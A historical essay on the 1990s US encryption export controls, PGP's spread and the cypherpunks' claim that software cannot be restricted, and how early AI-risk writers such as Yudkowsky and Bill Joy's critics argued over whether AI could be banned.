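# The 1990s crypto wars as a precedent for the futility of controlling software

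## Encryption and the US export rules of the 1990s

The crypto wars were a dispute between the US government and its critics that lasted most of the 1990s. They disagreed over public use and export of strong encryption, which has too many possible keys for even a government to try them all. The government relied mainly on export control, which requires a licence before a listed item, program or piece of information goes to foreigners. In January 2000 it dropped most of its restrictions. Many technologists drew from this the futility claim, that any attempt to restrict software will fail because copies get out and nobody can recall them. Some people have since applied the claim to artificial intelligence. Judging whether it applies there requires knowing what the government tried to control, and how.

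### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a number, written as a string of bits (ones and zeros). The procedure can be public because the secrecy depends on the key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares encryption to a combination lock on a safe. If the lock is well made, a burglar who doesn't know the combination can only try combinations one after another until the door opens. Cryptographers call trying keys this way "brute force".

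Until the 1970s the sender and the receiver needed the same key, which they had to agree on beforehand over a safe channel. That is inconvenient for people who have never met, such as most buyers and sellers on the internet. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key encryption. Each person has a pair of linked keys. She publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, but only her private key can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the crypto wars, traces the conflict to these developments because they gave ordinary people access to encryption, which had been close to a government monopoly.

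Most systems combine the two methods. They use public-key encryption to send the other party a conventional key, then encrypt the message with that key. The argument over export was mostly about the length of the conventional key.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each further bit doubles the work of trying them all. Forty bits give about 1.1 trillion values. A machine that tests a million a second gets through the lot in just under 13 days, and on average it will hit the right one halfway. The same machine fares much worse against longer keys:

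| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at a million a second | Where the length came up in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12.7 days | Software cleared for easy export from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,300 years | The government's own Data Encryption Standard |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 38 billion years | The Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | What customers wanted by the late 1990s |

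At the time, one expensive computer could test roughly a million keys a second. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics machine, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a large study of encryption policy that Congress had requested, describes the case. The summer before, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA had found a 40-bit key using about 120 workstations. The key protected an order form that a web browser from Netscape, then a leading browser maker, had sent in "secure" mode.

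Attackers could also do much better with specialized hardware than with a general-purpose computer. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 card with a reprogrammable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents a key, and that $10 million worth of custom chips would find a 56-bit key in six minutes. They recommended at least 75 bits for protection at the time, and 90 for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. They also noted that encrypting with a long key takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a short one. The reason for selling weak encryption was therefore legal rather than technical.

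### Encryption as a munition

For some decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were soldiers, diplomats or spies. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) compares its position to that of nuclear energy. Diffie co-invented public-key encryption and is not a neutral party. The United States had two licensing systems for exports. The State Department licensed weapons and other military goods, which it put on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. State put all encryption on the Munitions List, whatever its purpose, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

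Treating encryption as a military technology made sense until banks and then ordinary companies began to need it too. Regulators tried to sort ciphers into civilian and military by strength, as they could sort guns by calibre. This worked badly because the cipher that protects a large bank transfer will protect a military secret equally well.

A company that wanted to export an item on the Munitions List generally needed an individual licence, and its application had to name both the product and the actual customer. Software makers who sold through resellers often did not know who that was. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than the buyer had allowed for the whole purchase. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse on broad grounds of national interest, and no court could review its decision. For products on its own list, the Commerce Department had to decide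 within 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreigners could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Much of the lobbying of the early 1990s was therefore about which list a product belonged on.

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council identified two aims behind the export rules. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, and to see what American companies were building, since any firm that wanted to export had to ask permission. The first aim was limited to delay; senior intelligence officials already accepted that interception would get harder in the long run, whatever they did.

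The controls deliberately left some encryption unrestricted or less restricted. Americans could make, buy and use any encryption at home, and could import it freely. Banks could get strong encryption for money transactions. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering went on the less restrictive Commerce list. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys would get quick approval if they used one of two ciphers from RSA Data Security. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit key length and found none. Its best guess was that the figure was a political compromise.

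That deal led companies to weaken their products. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in the United States and Canada with keys of up to 128 bits. Because foreigners could reach its free download, Netscape limited the keys there to 40 bits, and far more Americans used the download than the boxed version. Microsoft shipped version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace with a stronger one, though many never would. Other firms made one weak product for everybody. A typical American computer company earned more than half its revenue abroad, and a second version required extra marketing and support and showed foreign customers that they were getting the weaker one.

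So the export rules lowered security in the United States, where the law did not restrict encryption. Diffie and Landau doubt that this was a side effect. They say the government came to use the controls at least as much to influence the domestic market as the foreign one.

### From Clipper to January 2000

The export rules did not restrict strong encryption inside the United States. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the telephone company AT&T announced a mass-market encrypted phone in 1992 that would have defeated police wiretaps, and the White House responded on 16 April 1993 by announcing the Clipper chip. The chip was telephone hardware that combined a strong cipher with a way for the police to decrypt calls.

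The cipher, Skipjack, was an NSA design with 80-bit keys, and its workings were secret. The government could gain access to calls through "key escrow". Every chip had a unique key, and the government kept a copy, split in two. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part and the Treasury Department held the other, so neither could listen in alone. During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data with the scrambled speech. This block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, contained what an eavesdropper would need to recover the key for that conversation, but it was unreadable without the chip's unique key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would get both parts from the two agencies, combine them, open the block and decrypt the call.

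Clipper was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of the devices that the market would follow. Kehl and colleagues report that only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong cipher and shut out the police. The receiving chip checked the access field only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a sender could use brute force, generating bogus fields until one passed. By 1996 Clipper had failed, and the Justice Department had been the only significant buyer of the phones.

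Officials kept pursuing key escrow after the Clipper chip. From 1995 they offered software companies easier export of products with keys of up to 64 bits if approved third parties held copies of the keys. The companies mostly disliked this proposal too.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, but he also took away much of what made the Commerce list attractive. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. His executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), freed officials from the duty to consider whether foreigners could already get comparable products elsewhere, and gave the Justice Department a vote on the bodies that reviewed licences. *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), a memorandum issued the same day, directed Commerce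 to treat encryption source code (the form of a program that people write and read) as a product and not as information, citing its "functional capacity". It also directed Commerce to count posting such code on an internet site accessible to foreigners as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it in the country. By then PGP, a free encryption program from 1991, had long since reached users abroad, and Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, was in court claiming a free-speech right to publish his own code.

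The regulation that carried out the transfer, published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December, let companies export 56-bit products for a transition period if they committed to building "key recovery", a new name for escrow. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products, but by then customers had come to expect 128 bits.

The government made its large concession a year later, while a bill to relax the controls was on its way to the House floor. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that export restrictions would largely stop depending on key length, and the new regulations followed on 14 January 2000. A company could now export a retail encryption product of any strength after a single technical review, which the government was supposed to finish in thirty days. Someone who published open source code on the web only had to notify the Commerce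 Department.

The United States largely, but not completely, gave up its export controls on encryption. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that exports to countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism remained banned. Companies still needed approval to sell many non-retail products to foreign governments. The retail category also excluded products for protecting large communications networks, and Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems are the main target of American interception. They call the resulting rules "a clever compromise" between business and the intelligence agencies.

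### The terms on the AI side

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Zimmermann wrote PGP line by line, whereas developers give a modern AI model its abilities by training it. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's output is good. These numbers are called the model weights, and they are enough to run the model on the right hardware. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

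Somebody who downloaded an encryption program in 1993 had the whole program on a disk and could copy it for a friend. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone with enough storage can download and copy. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's machines. Users send requests over a network and can copy only the answers they get back.

The United States dominated the world's software industry, yet it spent a decade trying to keep some fairly short encryption programs from spreading, and then stopped trying. Two things must be true for this to show that a ban on AGI is hopeless. First, the controls must have failed, and failed because encryption was software, rather than because businesses badly wanted it or because the courts and Congress were moving against the controls. Second, AGI must resemble encryption in whatever respect made the difference, even though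 an ordinary personal computer could run encryption software in 1993 and no programmer has ever written an AGI at a desk.

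## The case that software cannot be restricted: cypherpunks and PGP

The cypherpunks, activists who spread encryption software to protect privacy from the state, were the most certain that the controls would fail. They started meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 1992 and did most of their arguing on a mailing list, which had 500 to 700 subscribers two years later. Many were students or programmers, and many were libertarians. Their slogan, "Cypherpunks write code", meant roughly that they preferred building privacy tools to talking about them. Timothy May, a co-founder of the movement, guessed in *The Cyphernomicon* (1994), his book-length list of questions and answers about it, that fewer than one subscriber in ten wrote any serious code.

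### What the cypherpunks claimed

Eric Hughes, another founder, set out the group's aims in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993). He starts from the idea that an open society needs privacy, which he defines as the power to choose what one reveals about oneself. In an extract kept in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, he writes that cypherpunks don't much care whether anyone approves of their software, and that nobody can destroy a program or shut down a system that is spread widely enough. The same archive includes his forecast that cryptography will "ineluctably spread over the whole globe". He adds that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate, so people would have to adopt these systems together.

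May thought governments "essentially cannot stop" most uses of cryptography short of setting up a police state, and probably not even then. He wrote that the question of why the government wouldn't simply ban encryption had "always been the Number One Issue", and one of his answers was that it was too late. Personal computers were everywhere and already ran dozens of compression and encryption programs. To enforce a ban, officials would have to pick out encrypted messages from other network traffic, and an encrypted file looks much like a compressed one. People could also hide messages inside other data, send them straight to satellites, or pass them from hand to hand as Soviet dissidents did with banned writing. In a post to the list, May also pointed out that the leading encryption program produced ordinary blocks of text, which any mail program would carry, and he thought it very difficult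 to control what people put in a block of text.

May drew a strategy from this, which he called "fire and forget" crypto. The goal, he wrote, was to get strong encryption out in a way that made it "unstoppable, unrecallable". Most people would not have to use it, and planting the tools at key sites outside the United States might be enough.

May was less sure of the outcome than these phrases suggest. In *The Road to Crypto Anarchy* (September 1996), he described a country heading for either a surveillance state or something close to anarchy, which he favoured. He thought each terrorist attack pushed it towards surveillance and each new remailer (a server that forwards email without the sender's name) pushed it towards anarchy. Once there were enough encrypted channels, it would be too late to crack down. He put his side's chance of winning at about 80%, and the chance that it had already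 won at perhaps 30%. So five years after PGP's release, the movement's most prolific theorist thought the outcome was probably still undecided.

### How PGP got out

That program was Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which is older than the cypherpunk movement. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote it so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. He hurried to finish it in the first half of 1991 because he feared that publishing such software would soon be illegal. Senator Joe Biden's anti-crime bill, Senate Bill 266, contained a nonbinding "sense of Congress" resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," Zimmermann recalls in Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*.

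*PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001) describes how PGP was released. Zimmermann had missed five mortgage payments while writing the program. On 5 June 1991 he sent it to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for peace activists and other grassroots groups that was accessible worldwide. Goen put it on many dial-up bulletin boards around the country and on a source code newsgroup on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups in which each computer passed new postings on to others. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann knew little about Usenet and believed that the tag controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory and had little effect on where the copies travelled.

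Zimmermann had planned to release one version for MS-DOS, the standard system on personal computers, and go back to paid work, but volunteers around the world pressed him to let them help. In September 1992 they released PGP 2.0 together, for several kinds of computer and in about ten foreign languages. By late 1994 very little of his original code was left, mostly a library for arithmetic on very large numbers that he had first written in 1986.

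Shortly after version 2.0 came out, the US Customs Service took an interest, and Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation for violating the Arms Export Control Act. A grand jury in San Jose was still considering the case in September 1994. Zimmermann had hoped that PGP would spread abroad, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) explains that he couldn't say so during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. He also kept quiet about Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on version 2.0 and lived within easy reach of US prosecutors.

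In January 1996 the government dropped the case without charging Zimmermann. In *Strong Cryptography*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Reinhold (1999) says this was apparently because investigators could not establish who had exported the program. That is plausible, since Goen posted PGP to Usenet in the United States and other people's computers carried it over the border. The investigation also gave PGP a lot of publicity. Zimmermann said in 1994 that the government had probably made the program more popular by going after him.

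### Six thousand pages of source code

During the investigation, Zimmermann published PGP's complete source code as a printed book, *PGP Source Code and Internals* (MIT Press, 1995). Readers could scan the pages and recover the code with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of print into text. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) openly says he expected the government to find it politically hard to ban a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared another book containing encryption code for export, Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. Zimmermann applied for the same clearance and said it would be interesting to see where the process led.

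In September 1995, Michael Hortmann (1995) reported from the University of Bremen, in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, that his students had scanned the whole book of PGP source code, producing about 150 megabytes of images, and had begun the OCR. The book's foreword warned that export might be illegal without clearance, but international book distributors seemed to take no notice. Hortmann expected partly automatic editing to catch most of the misread characters and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, to detect the rest. He planned to keep the scans and every intermediate file so that nobody could suspect him of downloading the code illegally. He would publish only once he was convinced that this was legal.

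After the case ended, Zimmermann founded a company, PGP Inc., and printing the code became routine. The Computer History Museum has a three-volume set from December 1996, *Pretty Good Privacy 3.0 Pre-Alpha source code*, whose second and third volumes run to 1,138 and 1,582 pages. The PGP 5.0 books followed in mid-June 1997, before the program was released, with 6,000 pages of code in 12 volumes. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, Ståle Schumacher and other activists bought the books and had them taken to Norway to be scanned. By 13 August the proofread code was on a University of Oslo website.

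This was legal because the Commerce Department's rules, which covered encryption code on a disk or a website, exempted the same code in a printed book. Gene Hoffman, who worked for PGP Inc., describes in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) how the company tested the exemption. It printed the code in OCR-B, a typeface designed for scanning, and took copies to Bay Area bookshops, hoping one would ship a set abroad. That took too long, so Hoffman packed a FedEx box and gave it to a man who went by Lucky Green at a cypherpunk meeting, and Green sent it off. The Commerce Department called in the company's lawyer, who was then worried enough about an FBI raid to have the developers take their computers home every night. Two weeks later an official phoned to say that selling a book was not illegal. Hoffman was writing from memory 23 years later, and his chronology is unreliable. He says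 encryption left the Munitions List a few months after this inquiry, but Clinton had ordered the transfer in November 1996.

Scanning got quicker with practice. Each printed line carried a checksum, a short number calculated from its characters, which exposed misreadings. It also raised some false alarms because it counted invisible spaces. An earlier international version had needed a coordinated group of proofreaders, but Ingmar Camphausen reported in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (1998) that two people, Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, had done all the work for PGP 5.5. In a February 1999 message that Max Inux forwarded as *PGP 6.0.2 source is availabile !* (1999), Schumacher announced that the books for version 6.0.2 were done too and asked for help compiling the code, since he didn't have all the tools.

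PGP 5.0 got out of the country without the scanners. Someone had already posted the source code on a Dutch site, without claiming that the export was legal, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported -- Legally?* (1997). Scanning 6,000 pages gave the activists a lawful copy. Hortmann had complained in 1995 that producing legal versions of PGP outside the United States took a lot of extra work. The books helped people who cared about the law, since everyone else had PGP anyway. They also showed how odd it was for the government to control a program on a disk but not the same program on paper.

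In 1995 Adam Back, at the University of Exeter in England, wrote the RSA public-key method in three lines of Perl and suggested that people use it as their email signature. The code soon appeared on a "munitions" T-shirt, which made the same point as a joke. Route Fifty's *The latest weapon in encryption war* (1996) called it a "T-shirt bomb" and reminded readers that taking one out of the country would mean exporting munitions. May thought the shirts did not weaken the export controls. May wrote that activists should learn to think like the officials, who would worry if RSA Data Security moved its core development to Zurich.

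### Why the copies kept coming

As an argument, the futility claim has five premises, and PGP supports some of them better than others.

Copying software costs almost nothing, so anyone who receives a program can supply everyone else. PGP's release in June 1991 is the clearest evidence. Zimmermann gave the program to two people and had no budget for distribution, yet it spread around the world.

Code can also be turned into text and back again. A government that wants to stop a program at the border therefore has to stop books as well, which in the United States raises the question of free speech. The PGP books show that even thousands of pages of code can be converted with all the errors removed. But the labour grows with the length of the program, which weakens the premise. Three lines of code fit on a shirt, while PGP 5.0 took volunteers much of the summer of 1997.

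Border controls on software have to work every time, because one copy abroad is enough to defeat them. Hoffman's single FedEx box illustrates this, as does PGP 2.6.2, which MIT offered only to Americans. In January 1996, Schumacher (1996) released an international edition based on MIT's code, *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.3i*, with a warning that it was probably illegal to use inside the United States but fine in almost every other country.

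If foreigners can write their own encryption programs, export controls fail even when they stop all software from leaving the country. Zimmermann had taken his encryption methods from the open academic literature, which people in other countries could read as easily as he could, and Back's three lines came from England. PGP is a less clear example, since the foreign volunteers who rewrote it started from American source code. Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried that the published code would teach many people how to build strong public-key software. If Morris was right, the NSA didn't think the literature alone had already taught them.

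The last premise is that people want the software, because somebody has to copy, scan and rewrite it. Zimmermann recalls a "feeding frenzy" and a lot of pent-up demand. The demand did not have to come from a majority, since a few thousand keen users could keep a program in circulation whatever the rest of the country thought. In a 1993 *Wired* article by Steven Levy, which Elon University excerpts, May admitted that his side would lose if Americans voted on cryptography.

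The argument also rests on the assumption that a copy of the software is all anyone needs. This was true of PGP, since anyone with a copy of version 1.0 could run it on an ordinary personal computer without anyone's permission or further help from Zimmermann.

### Recalling a program and preventing one

People who cite PGP often conflate the claim that nobody can recall a published program with the far larger claim that no government can keep any software from being made or used.

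PGP is a very strong example of software that could not be recalled once it was released. By the time Customs began investigating, volunteers had already translated the program into about ten languages and adapted it to half a dozen kinds of computer, and convicting Zimmermann would not have deleted any of those copies.

PGP's release is weak evidence that prevention is impossible. Zimmermann rushed to publish because he thought a law might work if it came first, and he described the release as an effort to preempt suppression. He also came close to not publishing. A week beforehand, he learned that several big companies backed a rival email standard, expected it to crush PGP, and briefly considered giving up. Somebody else might well have written a similar program, but that depends on how many people had the skill and the motive, which we can't infer from how fast PGP spread after June 1991.

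PGP also never faced a ban on use, since Americans were always free to use encryption domestically. May believed that such a ban would require extensive police intrusion, which is a claim about the burden of enforcement. He also predicted that if strong encryption from a "Netscape-Zurich" began to sell well in the United States, "some law will be passed to restrict it".

May was even more pessimistic about digital cash. Hughes had written the first cypherpunk remailer in a weekend, including a first day spent learning Perl, but digital cash had still not caught on after years of discussion. This was partly because the software was harder to write. May also thought that the authorities would quickly shut down anyone who set up a bank on cypherpunk principles, because a bank has to deal with other banks, regulators and tax collectors. A cypherpunk could write the banking software at home but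 could not run the bank in secret and still have the rest of the financial system accept it.

Reinhold's Cato paper shows how easily the two conclusions get confused. He compares the US government to King Canute ordering back the tide, and calls the futility of export controls "a simple matter of fact" because strong encryption is already available around the world. His evidence, which includes a list of twenty web pages, shows that anyone who looked for strong encryption could find it. But he also blames the controls for discouraging companies from building encryption into operating systems and computer chips, and for leading mass-market software makers to ignore security. If he is right about both, the controls failed to stop people who sought out PGP but were fairly effective against the far larger number who used whatever came with their computer.

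## How the encryption precedent reached early writers on AI risk

Several of the people who first argued about whether anyone could stop AI had watched the encryption controls fail, and at least one had helped to defeat them. There is only limited evidence that this experience led them to conclude that banning AI was futile. Only a few early writings discuss encryption controls and a ban on AI together, and one of them draws the opposite conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky published the fullest early argument against a ban in 2001. He based it on the falling price of computing power and compared AI with nuclear weapons.

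### Two mailing lists with the same people on them

The Extropians were a group of libertarians, active online in the 1990s, who hoped technology would free people from limits such as ageing. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a retrospective on the discussion site LessWrong, names Yudkowsky among the prominent members, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, who both later wrote a good deal about advanced AI. It also names Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP 2.0, and Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, who designed early schemes for digital cash.

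Timothy May, the cypherpunk theorist, also posted on the Extropians' mailing list, where he explained his "crypto anarchy" to newcomers and told them about the cypherpunks list. In a September 1993 exchange, *Re: META: Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!* (1993), subscriber Richard Kennaway wrote that he had been about to filter out a tiresome thread when he realised he was reading the cypherpunks list, not the Extropians'. May replied that the Extropians' filtering software was apparently based on a program by Perry Metzger, "yes, our own Perry". May seems to have left the Extropians by June 1994. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, sent the cypherpunks the Extropians list's latest traffic figures and teased "Tim" about how quiet it had become without him.

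In 2001 Finney, in *Re: Extropians in NY Times Book Review*, objected to a description of the Extropians as people who expected encryption to bring down the nation-state. He thought the description fitted the cypherpunks better, but he confirmed that there was "considerable overlap between the two groups".

The people who later wrote about AI risk had almost certainly heard the cypherpunk argument, probably many times, but membership lists can't show whether they applied it to AI.

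### Two posts about banning encryption

At the end of 1996, someone on the Extropians list asked whether the American encryption ban was really as easy to get around as it looked. Yudkowsky (1997), then seventeen, replied in *Re: Encryption Regulations* on 1 January, two days after the Commerce Department published its new rules. "The ban is a joke," he wrote. He cited the code printed in Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which was legal to export on paper but not on a floppy disk, and the munitions T-shirt, which he believed required buyers to provide a notarized statement of US citizenship, "or something like that".

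Yudkowsky doesn't mention AI in this post. He is mostly making fun of the distinction between paper and disks, and a government can draw one silly distinction without every possible one being useless. The post does show that he shared the cypherpunks' contempt for the export rules four years before he wrote about banning AI.

Nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the list was discussing a poll that found wide support among Americans for a ban on "uncrackable" encryption. Another subscriber, J. R. Molloy (2001), reasoned in *Re: Americans back encryption controls* that if Congress could ban encryption products, it could also ban research leading to a technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would drive further progress. He thought the same voters would want both bans, and that Congress would be even harder to talk out of banning the research.

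Molloy was writing about what Congress could pass, and he didn't ask whether either ban would work. But he was worried twenty months after the government had dropped most of its export rules on encryption, which suggests that not all Extropians saw encryption as proof that nobody can restrict software.

### Bill Joy proposes relinquishment

The idea of banning such research was already familiar to Molloy's readers. Joy (2000) had warned in *Why the future doesn't need us*, *Wired*'s April 2000 cover article, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in autumn 1998. He proposed relinquishment, a deliberate decision by society not to develop the most dangerous technologies.

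Joy's article reached readers about two months after the new encryption rules of January 2000. On 15 March, Peter Trei, who worked at RSA Security, told the cypherpunks and a second cryptography list about it. If the failure of the encryption controls was an obvious answer to Joy, this seems an ideal time and audience for it, but Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, didn't use it. He urged people to take the article seriously, since Joy was no "nut" and had "reputation capital to burn". He worried about how others would use it. He called it "manna from heaven" for anyone who wanted tighter control over people, and expected opponents of privacy and anonymity to cite it. The journalist Declan McCullagh forwarded Trei's note to his own politics and technology list that evening.

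The Extropians were ruder, but they too objected mainly to what enforcement would involve. In *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, Finney (2000) accused Joy of wanting a surveillance state "that would dwarf anything in history" and of condemning billions to poverty by stopping economic growth. A longer post in the same thread complained that Joy had ignored the dangers of monitoring everyone's research. Its writer added only in the last lines that the proposal seemed impossible to carry out, then partly retracted this, having once thought the same about another writer's campaign against privacy that was now gaining support.

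Finney came closest to a cypherpunk argument about software a year later, just after Joy released JXTA, a system that helped computers running the same program find each other and communicate directly. In *Relinquish JXTA*, Finney (2001) was mainly trying to show that Joy was a hypocrite. He observed that Joy had built in nothing to stop people from using JXTA for research on AI or nanotechnology, and sarcastically suggested that the users' machines could hold a majority vote before some of them ran a given program. Finney thought Joy had left out any such feature because nobody would work on a project that others could easily shut down. The makers of the Clipper phone had run into a similar problem. Finney's point explains why people avoid restricted tools when they have a choice, but it doesn't show whether a government could take that choice away.

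Some critics argued that a ban on research would fail. *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000) quotes one of them at length for the Extropians. He thought that such bans had "no chance of success" and would need a global police state "even to fail plausibly". His precedents were the attempts to stop nuclear research in Iraq and North Korea, and a British law of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets. He blamed that law for the fact that German missiles later hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. He does not mention encryption in the quoted passage. His North Korean example has held up better than his Iraqi one. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but the Americans who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no active weapons programme.

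Joy had a better reception outside these lists. According to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), an Extropian's disappointed summary, the magazine's July issue carried replies from 85 readers, most of them favourable. Kurzweil took a middle position. He thought abandoning broad fields would drive them underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with all the expertise, but he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular technologies to give the world more time to develop defences. He was comparing AI to commonly banned goods, which people go on making in secret, and that comparison applies to physical goods as well as software.

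### Yudkowsky's argument from computing power

By 2001 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His book-length paper *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) described how to build an AI with the goal of benefiting people. Near the end, he explained why he opposed banning or regulating AI.

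Yudkowsky began with hardware. A single chip in March 2001 could do about a billion operations a second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years, a trend known as Moore's Law. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought it depended on how clever the researchers were, because more computing power can make up for a poorer understanding of the problem. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line, far above human ability but slowly descending, with a row of peaks below it for the best current projects. Someone creates AI when the line touches the highest peak. The line then keeps descending until "any good hacker" can create one, and eventually somebody might do so by accident.

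He thought that giving an AI good motives took deep understanding, so faster computers would not make it easier. He therefore expected delay to make things worse. The first people able to build an AI would be exceptionally capable, and so the most likely to get its motives right. Later, less capable people could build one too.

His argument against relinquishment follows from this. A ban on cloning or genetically modified food can succeed by keeping the technology rare. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", meaning that a ban has to prevent anyone from developing them even once. Joy kept writing that "we" must give these technologies up, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of the countries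 that had refused to join, then of smaller groups, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He told anyone who proposed halting Moore's Law to first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons as a test case, since they have few or no civilian uses.

Yudkowsky's argument resembles the one from PGP in that a single failure is enough to defeat the control. But PGP spread because one man wrote it and everyone else copied it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, each group builds its own AI once it can afford the hardware, so there is no counterpart to the books and FedEx boxes that got past the export rules. The nearest parallel is that foreign programmers could write their own encryption from the published literature, which he doesn't mention.

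Yudkowsky's argument also has a weakness that the cypherpunks' argument lacked. It requires chips to keep improving and to keep reaching everyone. If governments could control who got the chips, the hacker in the basement might never have enough of them. Yudkowsky saw this objection but answered it only with the remark about nuclear weapons, which helps him less than he supposed. Nuclear states have refused to disarm, so he had reason to doubt that everyone would agree to a ban. But no small group or individual has built a nuclear weapon in the eighty years since the first one, largely because the materials are so hard to get.

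He opposed regulation for a different reason, which did not depend on whether programs leak across borders. He expected Congress to choose rules that sounded safe but, in his view, would not work, such as unbreakable commands modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He also thought compliance with better rules would be very hard to check. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code in well-separated parts), under which a programmer who didn't understand the idea would produce code that only looked modular.

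Yudkowsky thought both policies would do harm, so he recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and speeding it up. Supporters of a ban achieve nothing until they have enough political power to impose it, whereas a research project can be of some use from the start. He also thought a failed ban would be worse than none, because it would end open research on making AI safe and leave the lead to people who cared less about safety. The Singularity Institute had therefore started its own project to build a friendly AI.

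Eugen Leitl, who thought AI might well be catastrophic, wrote to the Extropians that Joy was "right on the money" and that researchers should "just hold the horses until we're ready". In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* with a choice between two gambles. In the first, relinquishment has a 1% chance of removing the risk altogether and a 99% chance of failing and leaving a 60% risk of disaster, because rogue groups would then develop the technology in secret. In the second, going ahead carries a 20% risk. On these figures, relinquishment has a total risk of about 59% (0.99 × 60%), so going ahead is far safer.

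The figures are made up for illustration, but they show what his conclusion depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a ban works. The total risk under a ban is then (1 − *p*) × 60%, which is less than 20% once *p* is above two thirds. Everything therefore turns on how likely a ban is to work, and this is exactly what a historical precedent might help someone estimate. Yudkowsky put it at 1% without citing one. Nor do the two gambles cover what Leitl had asked for, which was a delay. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl would first have to explain why slowing down reduces risk, in as much detail as he himself had explained why it increases risk. (Many years later he changed his mind and called for an international ban.)

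The institute kept this strategy of promoting friendly AI but changed some of the reasons for it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would require new insight, not just faster chips. That made AI sound more like encryption than it had in 2001, since an insight is easy to copy and hard to intercept. But they did not mention encryption when they explained why a global treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce. Their two reasons were the benefits people would hope to get from AI and the competitive advantage it would bring.

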